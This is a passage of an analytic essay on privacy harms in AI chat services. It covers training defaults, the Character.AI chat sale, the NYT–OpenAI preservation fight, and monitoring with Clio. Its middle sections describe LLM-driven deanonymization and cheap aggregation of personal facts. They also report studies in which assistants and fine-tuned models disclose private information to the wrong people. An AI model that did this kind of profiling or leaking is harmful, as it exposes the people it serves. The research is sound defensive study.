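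If the pharmacy's model is personal data, the customer's rights to correction and erasure can apply to the model as well as the database. Filtering the chatbot's output might stop it from repeating her question, but would not change the model's parameters. Nasr and colleagues showed that a chatbot can retain a lot of training data that its ordinary responses don't reveal. OWASP AI Exchange calls it good practice to retrain a model without a deleted user's data. Retraining a large model after every request would be extremely expensive, whereas leaving her conversation out of the first training run would have cost almost nothing.

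## Privacy harms that involve no security failure

When the pharmacy trained its model on old conversations, every program that read the lithium question had permission to do so. A chat company can also pass a security audit while selling people's messages along with the business, for example, or giving them to an assistant that repeats them to the wrong person. Strangers can also use language models to infer unstated facts about people from text those people published themselves.

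### Training on chats by default

According to Mireshghallah and Li, by September 2025 all the major providers trained on consumers' chats unless the consumer opted out. Anthropic had been the exception, training only on material that users explicitly reported to it, but that month it dropped this policy and gave users until September 28 to opt out of the new one. For users who didn't opt out, it also extended how long it keeps their chats from 30 days to five years.

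The table gives the terms as they stood that month. Providers change them often, as Anthropic's reversal shows.

| Provider | Training on consumers' chats | What an opt-out or deletion did not reach |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | On unless the user opted out | Chats the user had rated, which the company could keep for up to 10 years |
| OpenAI | On for free and Plus users unless they opted out | The whole conversation around any answer the user had rated |
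| Google (Gemini) | On by default for adults, but not for paying subscribers' prompts | Chats that human reviewers had read, which Google kept for up to three years |
| xAI (Grok) | On for all users of X unless they opted out | Anything xAI had already used in training |

Under OpenAI's terms, pressing a feedback button allowed the company to train on the entire conversation, even if the user had opted out of training. Choosing the better of two answers could have a similar effect. Suppose someone who takes lithium had opted out and asked ChatGPT about ibuprofen. ChatGPT said the two were safe together, and she pressed thumbs-down because she knew this was wrong. OpenAI could then train on the conversation, including anything she had said earlier about her psychiatrist. It had her permission in the sense that its terms explained this, but she thought she was reporting a mistake.

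Engineers need some context, because a thumbs-down alone doesn't show what went wrong. They could ask the user at that moment whether she wants to send the conversation, or collect only the last question and answer.

Sometimes an app's developer gives permission to share text that its users wrote. Many apps pass their users' text to a model provider, and OpenAI has offered developers free daily use of its models in return for sharing that traffic. OpenRouter has offered free models that log every prompt and reply. If the pharmacy accepted such an offer, it would save money and the provider would get realistic medical questions. The customer would get nothing and would probably never hear of the arrangement.

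Providers have a reasonable case for learning from real conversations. People misspell drug names, ask three things at once and forget to mention the dose, while test questions written by staff are rarely like that. A model trained on such conversations may give the next customer a safer answer. Users who benefit from other people's chats have some reason to contribute their own, and those who object can refuse. OpenAI made refusing easier in April 2024, when it gave users separate controls for training and chat history, which it had previously tied together.

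The weak point in this case is the default. Many people never open the settings, so keeping the default is poor evidence that they agree to it. Some are also mistaken about what they have agreed to. Research that Mireshghallah and Li cite found that some users believed a paid subscription guaranteed the security of their data, yet ChatGPT Plus had the same training default as the free version. OpenAI and Anthropic did, however, exclude large business customers' data from training by default. The companies could evidently build good models without that data, and they gave the stronger protection to the customers who could negotiate for it.

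### Shared chats in search results

In 2025, Google's search engine listed ChatGPT conversations that users had shared with other people. A share button typically puts a copy of the chat at its own web address, where anyone with the link can read it without signing in. If the link appears on a public page, a search engine can follow it and index the chat like any other page. More than 370,000 shared Grok conversations became searchable in this way.

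Everyone involved had permission. The user pressed the share button, the company published the page, and the search engine copied a public page. But a customer who sends her sister a link to the lithium conversation expects her sister and perhaps her brother-in-law to read it, not a colleague who searches for her name.

The company meant these pages to open for anyone with the link, so no access rule was missing, unlike in the open databases behind many AI apps. The problem was that people misunderstood what the button did. It would have been easy to make the links expire, or to mark the pages so that search engines leave them out. A company could also say on the button that pressing it creates a public web page, though fewer people might then press it.

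### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk with invented characters, some of which call themselves therapists or physicians. The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and said in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) that it wanted to sell or license substantially all its assets, which included users' chats.

The company's privacy policy allowed it to transfer personal information if the business was sold, as Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*. But the same policy said that the company did not sell personal information "for monetary consideration", a promise Constantin (2026) quotes in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*. The chatbot also told users who asked that it would not share their conversations without their explicit permission, according to a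 filing by the US Trustee's office, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies.

A sentence generated by a model may not be a contract, but the company's own product gave this answer to a direct question, and far more people will have asked the chatbot than read the policy. The company had also updated the policy on July 1, while it was looking for a buyer. The Trustee's office wanted to know whether earlier versions had mentioned a sale and how the company had told users about the changes.

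Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC made the first bid for the platform, offering $10 million. The company was one day old when Character.AI chose its bid as the starting point for the auction. Character.AI at first asked the court to keep the bidder's backer secret, then named the investment firm Octave Advisors. The contract, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, required a court order approving the transfer of chats without anyone's further consent. In the contract, Character.AI made promises about user consent and age checks, but these expired when the sale closed. The buyer made no privacy commitments of its own for the period after the sale.

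In late November, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale, which covered more than 21 million US accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to registered minors. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the data included IP addresses, location-related metadata and the risk scores the company had given to users it flagged. Users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts in the chats. Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*, an announcement by Oregon's Department of Justice, adds that the buyer would not have had to delete users' data on request. The attorneys general argued that state law prohibited the sale and asked the court to reject it or at least exclude children's conversations and other sensitive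 information.

The court also ordered a consumer privacy ombudsman to review any sale of user data, according to a statement by North Carolina's attorney general cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). Such an ombudsman advises the judge, who can restrict or block the sale.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a higher bid of more than $32 million. The company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that user information will move with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. Accounts of users under 18 and their associated data will not be transferred. As of December 5, no transfer had taken place. The court had scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8, and the company expected to complete the sale around December 31.

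Character.AI denies that this is a sale to a data buyer, because the new owner will run the same service. That is a fair point, since somebody who has talked with the same character for two years may be more upset to lose those conversations than to learn that a different company stores them. But it only justifies moving the chats of people who want to keep using the service. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, told Smalley that the sale of users' data should at the very least require them to opt in.

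Leaving out the minors' accounts meets part of the attorneys general's objection, though perhaps less than it seems. They wanted to protect chats that people wrote as minors, but someone who confided in a "therapist" character at 16 and is now 19 doesn't have an under-18 account, and neither does a child who gave a false date of birth. The deal also still includes adults' chats about suicide.

Better security would not have helped any of these people. Even if Character.AI encrypted every message and sent it securely to only the intended buyer, users would have the same objection.

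### Inference and aggregation

Removing the names before such a sale may not protect people much either. As Saubestre points out, months of detailed chats can identify a person without a name, and AI makes it easier to infer sensitive traits from those chats.

Suppose a woman posts on a forum under a made-up name. She mentions that she watched the *Challenger* launch on television in her third-grade classroom. The launch was in January 1986, so she is now about 49. In another post she complains about regular blood tests and says her doctor told her not to change how much salt she eats. A reader with medical knowledge might guess that she takes lithium. A language model has learned enough history and medicine to make both guesses, and it can do the same with ten thousand people's posts.

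A few such details can also be enough to find her. Suppose her posts show that she lives in a city of 500,000, and that she is a woman of 49 who teaches and plays the cello. If one resident in 80 is that age, half are women, one in 40 teaches and one in 200 plays the cello, the number of residents one would expect to match by chance is

500,000 × 1/80 × 1/2 × 1/40 × 1/200 ≈ 0.4.

A person who fits the whole description is therefore probably the author. The fractions are invented, and real traits are not independent (teachers may well be more likely to play the cello), but each new detail reduces the number of people who fit.

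Investigators have long been able to deanonymize online accounts by hand. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) shows that language models can do it at scale, linking accounts both to real identities and to each other. The attack consists of ordinary steps in which models summarize what a person has written, search for possible matches using embeddings, and rank the candidates. It worked better than older methods, which need structured data such as a table of film ratings with dates. Because most people's posts are prose, in many cases no attack was possible before.

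The attack required only publicly available models and their standard programming interfaces, so an attacker would need some money but no special access. A provider would struggle to block it, because honest customers also routinely summarize a person's posts, search for similar ones and rank the results, and no single request reveals the purpose.

The paper concludes that pseudonymity gives no meaningful protection online. This seems a little too strong, since the paper also says that each detail a person posts makes their pseudonym more likely to be linked to them. Someone who asks one question from a new account and never returns is much harder to identify than someone who has chatted under the same name for ten years. But long-term users keep online communities going, and the details that make their posts worth reading also make them identifiable.

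The finding also bears on *EDPS v SRB*, the EU ruling on coded data. As identifying people gets easier, more recipients have reasonable means of doing it, and some datasets that a company once shared as anonymous may no longer qualify.

In aggregation, the attacker starts with a name and wants to learn more about its owner. Mireshghallah and Li describe how ChatGPT's deep research tool, which searches the web and writes a report, found the name of someone's cat in a comment in a web page's HTML code, where hardly anyone would look. Websites sometimes ask for a pet's name when a user has forgotten her password, so this privacy loss could lead to a security failure. Citing earlier work, they say that such tools can collect childhood addresses, the former names of transgender people and answers to security questions for less than $1 per task. They put the tools' F1 score above 0.94, where 1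 is perfect. F1 combines the share of a tool's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds.

Collecting public information about a person can harm her privacy, even though the searcher has permission to read each page. Until recently, hardly anyone would spend a week collecting her old forum posts, her running times and the name of her cat. The effort required protected her from an angry former husband as well as from a mildly curious employer, but it no longer does now that the task costs a dollar. Some searches are useful, such as when a journalist wants to know whether a charity's director has a history of fraud.

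Wrong predictions about a person can do as much harm as false records. An insurer might charge the cellist more because a model predicted that she takes lithium when she doesn't.

### Assistants that tell the wrong person

An assistant with access to someone's email and calendar can disclose a secret using only the permissions its owner gave it. Suppose the lithium customer asks her assistant to tell her manager that she will be out on Thursday morning. It finds the appointment in her calendar and writes that she is seeing her psychiatrist about her dose. She had let it read the calendar and asked it to send the message, but she expected it to leave out the reason. A filter for prompt injection would find nothing wrong, because nobody has hidden instructions in her calendar.

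Models can make this mistake even when they carry a good deal of information about which disclosures are appropriate. In *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of four small open models, the numbers a model computes while it processes text, to detect whether a described disclosure was appropriate. On the team's own examples, the classifiers reached an AUC above 0.9 in the models' deeper layers, where 0.5 is guessing. Their best result on scenarios from a separate benchmark was 0.84.

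The models often disclosed the secrets anyway. The team had one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, act out 200 scenes, and sharing the information was appropriate in half of those scenes. A second AI model judged that Llama had leaked private information in 42.5 percent of the 200. If the judge counted only wrongful disclosures, Llama leaked in 85 of the 100 scenes where it should have withheld the information. On the separate 270-scene benchmark, it leaked in 24.1 percent of scenes.

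The researchers then adjusted the model's activations as it wrote, pushing them along three directions that corresponded to the type of information, the recipient and the terms of sharing. The leak rate in their own scenes fell from 42.5 to 5 percent. The pharmacy could use this method only if it ran an open model itself, because companies that sell access to a model through an interface don't normally let customers change its activations.

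Ordinary fine-tuning can make the problem much worse. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,000 requests of the kind people make to an office assistant, such as scheduling a meeting or finding a document. For each request they produced two answers that did the job equally well, one in which the assistant asked before looking in the user's emails or files and one in which it used whatever seemed relevant without asking. They then fine-tuned copies of six models, five from OpenAI and one open model from Meta, on one set of answers or the other.

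Neither set contained a privacy violation, because a personal assistant may reasonably look at its owner's calendar. To see what the models had learned, the team used a test of 493 unrelated scenarios, in which a model has to decide what it is appropriate to share. Accuracy fell by an average of 70.2 percent for the models that had learned to go ahead without asking, and by less than 1.5 percent for the others. These are relative changes. A model that had been right 90 percent of the time would, after an average fall, be right about 27 percent of the time:

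0.90 × (1 − 0.702) ≈ 0.27.

GPT-4o-mini did worst, with a fall of up to 98.1 percent. On a second test, which checks whether a model brings up things from earlier conversations where they don't belong, the average fall was 15 percent.

The training data in this experiment was perhaps not harmless, because it rewarded the models 3,000 times for using personal information without asking, which might lead them to share it without asking. The results on existing datasets are therefore a better guide to what a typical company would experience. When two models were trained on sympathetic conversations about emotional situations, their accuracy on the privacy test fell by 24.3 and 20.4 percent. With real customer support conversations, it fell by 17.1 and 18.9 percent. Training on school mathematics problems had almost no effect (1.7 percent).

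A company that didn't run a privacy test could easily miss this change. The models trained on sympathetic and customer support conversations scored within 2 percent of their earlier results on a test of harmful behavior, and at least as well as before on a test of common sense. From those results, the company would conclude that training had made its model warmer without causing new problems.

All the models in both studies are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may reveal less private information. Even so, the customer support result counts against the providers' argument that everybody benefits from training on real use. If the pharmacy fine-tuned a model on its own conversations to make it friendlier, the model might also become more likely to mention the lithium to the wrong person, even if it had memorized none of the messages. Repeating a privacy test after every round of fine-tuning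 would be sensible, just as engineers rerun tests after changing a program.

Some disclosures depend on things the model cannot know. Mireshghallah and Li mention voice mode, in which an assistant may read a private detail aloud in public. The same answer would have been harmless on a screen. Developers often rely on the user to watch an agent and stop it in time, but research cited by Mireshghallah and Li suggests that people are not good at spotting privacy harms by watching an agent work.

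### Research priorities and the single privacy tool

Little research addresses these problems. In Mireshghallah and Li's survey of 1,322 papers from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, 48.4 percent dealt with leaks of training data. Another 43.6 percent dealt with the exposure of chats, mostly through work on cryptography or on ways to train and run models without gathering everyone's data in one place. The remaining 8 percent covered inference, aggregation and leaks by agents. Work on agents made up 2.0 percent of the total, or about 26 papers.

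These figures probably overstate the neglect somewhat. Hardly anyone used language model agents before 2023, so a count that starts in 2016 would find few papers about them. Lawyers and social scientists have written a great deal about consent and the sale of data, but they mostly publish elsewhere. Some of the cryptographic work would also help with the harms described here. If a provider could answer the lithium question without being able to read it, it could not train on the question or sell it in a bankruptcy. But cryptography would not stop an assistant from telling the manager, because the assistant has to send her a message she can read.

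Other researchers have built tools that protect a user's text before it reaches the provider. Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, argue that most of these tools attempt the impossible task of protecting every user in every situation. They read 31 papers and found that more than three quarters proposed a method for all uses of a language model, while more than half did not cover when the method might fail. All 11 publicly available tools they examined were for general use.

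They want such a tool to give strong protection, preserve the quality of the answers, run quickly and cheaply, adapt to different subjects, and be easy for ordinary people to understand. They argue that these aims conflict, and illustrate this with three imaginary users. Avery is planning for a marathon and worries about targeted advertising, but will check the advice independently and so doesn't need it to be accurate. Sasha summarizes confidential documents at work and needs strong protection and accurate results, which the employer will pay for. Tao, who is not a native speaker of English, wants help with casual emails and cares most about speed. A tool that protected Sasha's documents well enough would be too slow for Tao.

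The lithium question shows the problem with the simplest method, removing sensitive words before sending the text. Deleting the customer's name does no harm, but if the software also deletes "lithium", the model can't warn her about ibuprofen. If the software leaves the word in, the provider still learns that somebody takes lithium, and other details in the conversation may show who. Only a tool designed for questions about medicines would keep the drug's name and hide everything around it.

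The survey of papers and tools shows that developers aim for universal protection, but it doesn't prove that they can't achieve it. In principle, one program could recognize each situation and choose a suitable method. Ganesh and colleagues reply that the more a tool adapts, the harder it is for a user to understand what it has done to her text and whether she can rely on it. This is plausible, but they base it on the limits of existing methods and don't test it on users.

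They recommend building language model services for specific purposes, testing privacy tools in the settings where people will use them, and teaching users more about privacy. Learning about privacy is a lot to expect of someone who only wanted to know what to take for her back. A service built for a specific purpose would suit the pharmacy well. Its chatbot only has to answer questions about medicines, so the pharmacy can decide in advance which details the model needs and keep the rest on its own server.

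## Where security and privacy support each other and where they conflict

Most privacy choices depend on security. Keeping the customer's name and address on the pharmacy's own server protects her only if an access rule stops other people and programs from fetching them. If she opts out of training, her choice is stored as a database entry, and the program that collects training data has to check that entry and skip her messages. An intruder who edits the entry cancels her choice without her knowledge. So does code that mistakenly checks someone else's entry, as in the flaw in Supabase's AI assistant.

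Good privacy practice helps security in return, mainly by leaving less for a thief to take.

### How much there is to steal

A service that deletes every chat after a fixed time always holds about

chats held = chats per day × days kept.

In September 2025, Anthropic went from keeping chats for 30 days to keeping them for five years for users who didn't opt out of training. A service that receives one million chats a day would hold 30 million chats under the shorter period and about 1.8 billion, or 61 times as many, under the longer one.

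Short retention protects old chats better than new ones. If an intruder copies every incoming chat for 60 days before being noticed, he gets another 60 million chats from either service, for a total of 90 million from the one with short retention and nearly 1.9 billion from the other. The deletion schedule doesn't help people who write during those 60 days, but it greatly benefits someone who wrote about suicide three years ago and has since recovered.

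Data minimization therefore covers how long a company keeps data as well as what it collects. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, says of OpenAI that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect all this data to begin with. That is a little unfair, since many users want to find their old chats again. But the pharmacy could keep the history its customer sees and, after a week, delete the copies in its logs and review queue, which she doesn't know exist.

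### Personal facts that open accounts

Privacy losses can also cause security failures. An attacker who uses an AI research tool to find the name of someone's cat may be able to answer a password-recovery question and choose a new password. If it is an email account, the attacker can then request password resets from the victim's bank and pharmacy and receive the links.

Recovery questions were weak even before anyone had such tools. Bonneau and colleagues at Google (2015), in *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery*, estimated that an attacker with one try would guess an English-speaking user's favorite food 19.7 percent of the time. The attacker didn't need to know anything about the user, because pizza is such a common answer. Less common answers used to be safer, but a leaked chat history or a quick search can now reveal them.

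*Deconstructing the Relationship Between Privacy and Security* (Technology and Society, 2017) plots the effectiveness of security measures against their effect on privacy, so a measure can serve both aims, only one, or neither. Encrypted web connections serve both. Requiring internet providers to keep records of their customers' activity for years may help investigators but harms privacy. A court ruling that restricts GPS tracking protects privacy but may hinder investigators. The article gives guessable recovery questions as an example of a measure that serves neither aim, because the website collects another personal fact about the user and the account gets almost no protection.

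The metaphor of balancing privacy against security can be misleading. Schneier (2011), in *Julian Sanchez on Balancing Privacy and Security*, quotes Sanchez's complaint that it leads people to assume that every loss of privacy must bring some gain in security. A company that gives up its users' privacy in the name of security should have to show how doing so improved security, and in some cases it can.

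### Watching for intruders and misuse

A company needs records to investigate a break-in, but those records rarely need to include the text of a chat. A log entry showing that engineer 12 opened conversation 884 at 2:05 p.m. is enough to reveal a snooping engineer, and it leaves out what the customer wrote. Such entries still reveal something about the customer, such as how often she writes and when, but much less than the conversation would.

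Misuse is harder to detect without reading conversations, because they contain the evidence. A user may ask for help with fraud, or split a request for malware into twenty innocent-looking questions across five accounts. Providers therefore run automatic classifiers on chats, keep the flagged ones, and have people read some of those.

Mireshghallah and Li took the retention periods in the table from the providers' policies in September 2025. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) also gives the 30-day limit for deleted ChatGPT conversations, except for data the company must keep for legal or security reasons.

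| Provider | Ordinary consumer chats | Flagged or reviewed chats |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Five years, or 30 days for users who opted out of training | Up to two years for the text and seven for the safety scores |
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | At least 30 days, with no fixed maximum |
| Google (Gemini) | 18 months by default | Up to three years for chats that human reviewers have read, even if the user deletes them |

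Under Anthropic's terms, flagging a message extends its retention most for users who asked for the most privacy by opting out of training. They expect the company to keep their messages for 30 days, but it may keep a flagged one for about two years. Users who allowed training have already agreed to five years. OpenAI also keeps ChatGPT's temporary chats for up to 30 days for safety purposes, which is longer than many people would guess from the name.

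Many flagged chats are probably innocent, even if the classifier is good. Suppose that 100 of a service's one million daily chats are really abusive. A classifier that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the rest will flag

0.9 × 100 + 0.005 × 999,900 ≈ 90 + 5,000 = 5,090 chats a day.

About 98 percent of these are false alarms. If the service keeps flagged text for two years, it will hold about 3.6 million innocent chats, disproportionately from people like nurses asking about overdoses, novelists planning murders, and people frightened by their own thoughts. The numbers are invented, but any search for rare behavior has this problem. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more abuse. Human reviewers can clear innocent users, but only by reading their messages.

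*Clio: Privacy-Preserving Insights into Real-World AI Use* (Tamkin et al., 2024) describes Clio, a system Anthropic built to learn from conversations without having staff read them. A model summarizes each conversation, with instructions to leave out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. The system discards groups that come from too few accounts, and a model checks the rest for private information. An analyst might learn that many people ask about drug interactions without seeing anyone's question.

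This greatly reduces the number of people who read chats, but the protection depends on models following instructions, and a model may leave in a detail that identifies someone. Google researchers responded in 2025 with *Urania*, a similar system with a differential privacy guarantee. With either system, a company still needs to know which account is responsible for abuse in order to ban it. When Anthropic runs Clio to find violations of its terms, a small number of authorized staff can therefore trace the results back to individual accounts.

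Clio works best for questions about users in general, such as whether a new kind of fraud is spreading. For those questions, a company no longer has a good reason to let analysts browse chats. To act against one person, the company still needs someone to read what that person wrote, and it can only limit who reads it and how often.

### The New York Times and the deleted chats

Deleting a chat keeps it from leaking, but also from being used as evidence. This conflict reached a federal court in Manhattan when news publishers tried to stop OpenAI from deleting its users' conversations.

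The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission to build AI products. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) recounts that a dozen similar cases went to one judge, Sidney Stein, in April 2025. The main question is whether training on copyrighted work is "fair use", which needs no license. The publishers also wanted to know how often ChatGPT had reproduced their articles for real users, which they could learn only from users' chats.

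In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI keep those chats. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, at first refused to order wholesale preservation. On May 13 she ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on.

The order covered users of the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and most developers who used OpenAI's models through its API. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions. Developers with a zero-retention agreement were unaffected because OpenAI never stored their data. The stronger protection again went mostly to organizations, while individual users had no say, even over private chats they had deleted.

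In a brief of May 23, OpenAI (2025) argued that the order made it break promises to people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. It compared the demand to making Google stop every Gmail user from deleting email in case someone had copied an article into a message. It said a duty to keep evidence has to be proportionate, and that by the publishers' own estimate only 0.006 percent of the data might be relevant. At that rate, a service would have to keep a million chats to preserve 60 that might be relevant.

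The publishers based their case for the order on an older rule that a company being sued must suspend its routine deletion of relevant documents. The Times had reminded OpenAI of this in January 2024. The publishers also suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall were more likely than others to delete the conversation, in which case the surviving chats would understate how often people got around paywalls.

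OpenAI called this speculation and offered a test. It would draw two anonymous random samples, one from the chats it normally kept and one that also included chats it would normally delete, and experts could compare them. This was sensible, because a sample is enough to find out whether deleted chats are different. OpenAI also offered to preserve the chats of any users whom the publishers could identify as having produced relevant output. This offer was less useful, because the publishers couldn't see the chats they would need to identify those users. The publishers rejected both offers.

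OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on September 26, 2025, but it still had to hold some data from April to September. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*, notes that it also had to keep data from accounts that the Times had flagged. OpenAI said it stored the older data securely and that only a small, audited legal and security team could access it. Users who had expected their data to be deleted had to rely on these access limits instead.

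By then the parties were fighting over chats that OpenAI had kept. The publishers first demanded 1.4 billion of them, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. They later asked for 120 million and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations. When Judge Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample with users' identifying details removed, OpenAI objected that this would give private data to the Times' lawyers and paid consultants. The publishers replied that the privacy argument was "simply a pretext" for withholding evidence (News Plaintiffs, 2025).

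Judge Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026, and rejected the argument that it would invade users' privacy, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. In March, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before the company had installed a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

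OpenAI had delivered the sample in December with 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool, about 950 per conversation, and Judge Wang called the result unusable. OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January. Chats are hard to de-identify for this purpose because removing every detail that might identify the user can also remove the copied article.

On July 9, 2026, News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI. They alleged that since the suit began, OpenAI had deleted billions of chats and compressed tens of billions more into a form it could not search. They also alleged that deletions continued after the May 2025 order and removed more than a million conversations selected for the sample. According to the motion, OpenAI had told the court that it could not readily search its logs even though it already had a set of 78 million de-identified conversations. The publishers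 want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that its logs showed substantial copying of their work.

OpenAI denies misconduct. It had told the court that the 78 million conversations came from the same body of data as the sample and were nothing new. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) reports that OpenAI, in its answer to the motion, accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case. In *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026), a company spokesman called the allegations "blatantly false" and said OpenAI would keep defending its users' privacy.

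In October, OpenAI said its expert had found 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is about one per 830,000 chats, which would still come to 12,000 in ten billion, and it counts only word-for-word copying. The publishers also object to ChatGPT's use of articles it looks up to answer a question, and they say the deletions left too few of those conversations in the sample. Both sides have asked Judge Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial. He had not ruled when Hendrix wrote in November 2026.

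OpenAI had the stronger argument about the May order. The court could have ordered it to set aside a random sample of the chats it was about to delete, which would have done far less harm to users, and the parties ended up relying on a sample anyway. OpenAI's argument about the 20 million chats was weaker, because it had proposed that number itself and had already removed identifying details. If the publishers can prove that OpenAI deleted part of the sample while the order was in force, its appeals to privacy will look even worse. But the users did nothing wrong either way, and none of them could have known in 2024 that their deleted chats might become evidence in the publishers' case.

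### Defenses that get in each other's way

The conflict can also arise inside a model, where a defense against one attack makes another attack easier. The best-known example comes from image classifiers. An attacker can often change the pixels of a picture so slightly that no person would notice, yet the model calls a cat a truck. The usual defense, adversarial training, looks for the worst small change to each training picture and teaches the model to answer correctly anyway. In place of the ordinary error on a picture *x* with label *y*, the training program reduces

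the maximum of error(*x* + *δ*, *y*) over all changes *δ* no larger than a limit *r*.

In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) used membership inference to test how such defenses affect privacy. On a standard set of small photographs, the attacker correctly guessed whether a picture was in the training data about 57 percent of the time for an ordinary model and about 75 percent for a defended one, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Across experiments with six defenses, the attacker's advantage over random guessing grew by up to 4.5 times.

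The defense increases leakage because the model has to learn to classify every slightly manipulated version of a training picture correctly, as well as the picture itself. Each picture therefore has more influence on the finished model. The model also becomes much more accurate on manipulated versions of its training pictures than on manipulated versions of new ones. One defended model was right about 96 percent of the time on the former but only about 47 percent on the latter. An attacker can use a gap that large to tell which pictures were in the training data.

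Szyller and Asokan (2023) later found other conflicts in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*. They studied methods that help owners prove that someone has stolen their model or data. Some of these methods stopped working well when combined with differential privacy or adversarial training. Watermarking, for instance, teaches a model odd answers to a few secret inputs, but differential privacy limits what a model can learn from a few unusual examples. Adjusting the settings did not produce a good compromise. Redesigning the ownership check resolved the conflict with differential privacy but not the one with adversarial training.

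Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2024) reviewed this research in *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*. They conjectured that overfitting and memorization explain most of the interactions. A defense that makes a model depend more on individual examples should increase privacy risks, and one that makes it depend less should reduce them. They used this conjecture to predict two interactions that nobody had studied, and confirmed both by experiment. Two predictions are limited evidence, but the explanation also fits what Song, Shokri and Mittal found.

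*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, presents a quick way to predict which defenses a developer can safely combine. The method considers the stage at which each defense acts and whether a later one would undo an earlier one. It was right for 81 percent of 30 new combinations, so it can help a developer choose which combinations to test, but it is not accurate enough to replace testing.

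Most of this work used classifiers much smaller than a chatbot, so the sizes of the effects may differ in chatbots, but the mechanism could still matter. Repetition increases memorization. If a provider trains its model to resist manipulation by repeatedly using a few thousand flagged conversations, the model might learn to refuse such requests but also memorize details about some of the people who made them, including the nurse who set off a false alarm. Using invented examples of manipulation instead would avoid that risk.

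### Running a model on data the provider can't read

Much of the conflict over monitoring and evidence arises because the provider can read the chats it answers. Confidential computing is meant to prevent that access by decrypting the text only inside a part of the machine that the machine's operator can't see into.

Meta uses this method for some AI features in WhatsApp. WhatsApp encrypts messages between users' phones, so Meta's servers can't read them or summarize a busy group chat. In 2025, Meta described a service for this purpose in *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp*. Meta began offering summaries of unread messages in the United States that June.

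The model runs in a virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that stays inside the chip. Meta's administrators can start and stop the virtual machine, but if they look at its memory, they see only scrambled data. The graphics processors that do most of the model's computation have a similar protected mode.

Before sending any messages, the phone uses a procedure called remote attestation to verify that it is connected to such a machine. When the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software loaded into it and signs a report containing that fingerprint, using a key that the phone can trace to the chip's manufacturer. The phone checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint on a list of approved software that an outside company helps to audit. The connection also ties the report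 to an encryption key held by that virtual machine. Otherwise, an impostor could forward a genuine report with their own key. If these checks pass, the phone encrypts the messages so that only the virtual machine can decrypt them.

An outside relay hides the phone's internet address from Meta, and an anonymous credential proves that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp user without revealing which one. The virtual machine keeps no messages after it returns the summary.

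Users still have to trust several parties. The fingerprint proves which software is running, but somebody competent has to examine that software to check that it doesn't copy messages into a log. The relay's operator must not pool information with Meta. Meta also writes the app on the phone, which has access to every message before these protections apply. The whole system depends on the chip makers, because anyone who obtains a processor's signing key can produce a convincing report for a machine with no protection.

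Researchers have repeatedly attacked that last point:

- In BadRAM (2024), they used about $10 of equipment to make a memory module misreport its size. Two addresses then led to the same memory, which let them get around AMD's protection and forge its attestation reports. AMD released a firmware update.
- In Battering RAM (2025), they put a $50 circuit board between the processor and the memory. It behaved normally during the startup checks and began redirecting addresses afterwards, which defeated protections from both Intel and AMD.
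- In TEE.fail (2025), they recorded traffic to newer memory with less than $1,000 of equipment. The encryption always turned the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text, and from these patterns they recovered secret keys, including Intel's attestation keys. With forged reports, they could also make it appear that Nvidia's protected mode was on when it wasn't.

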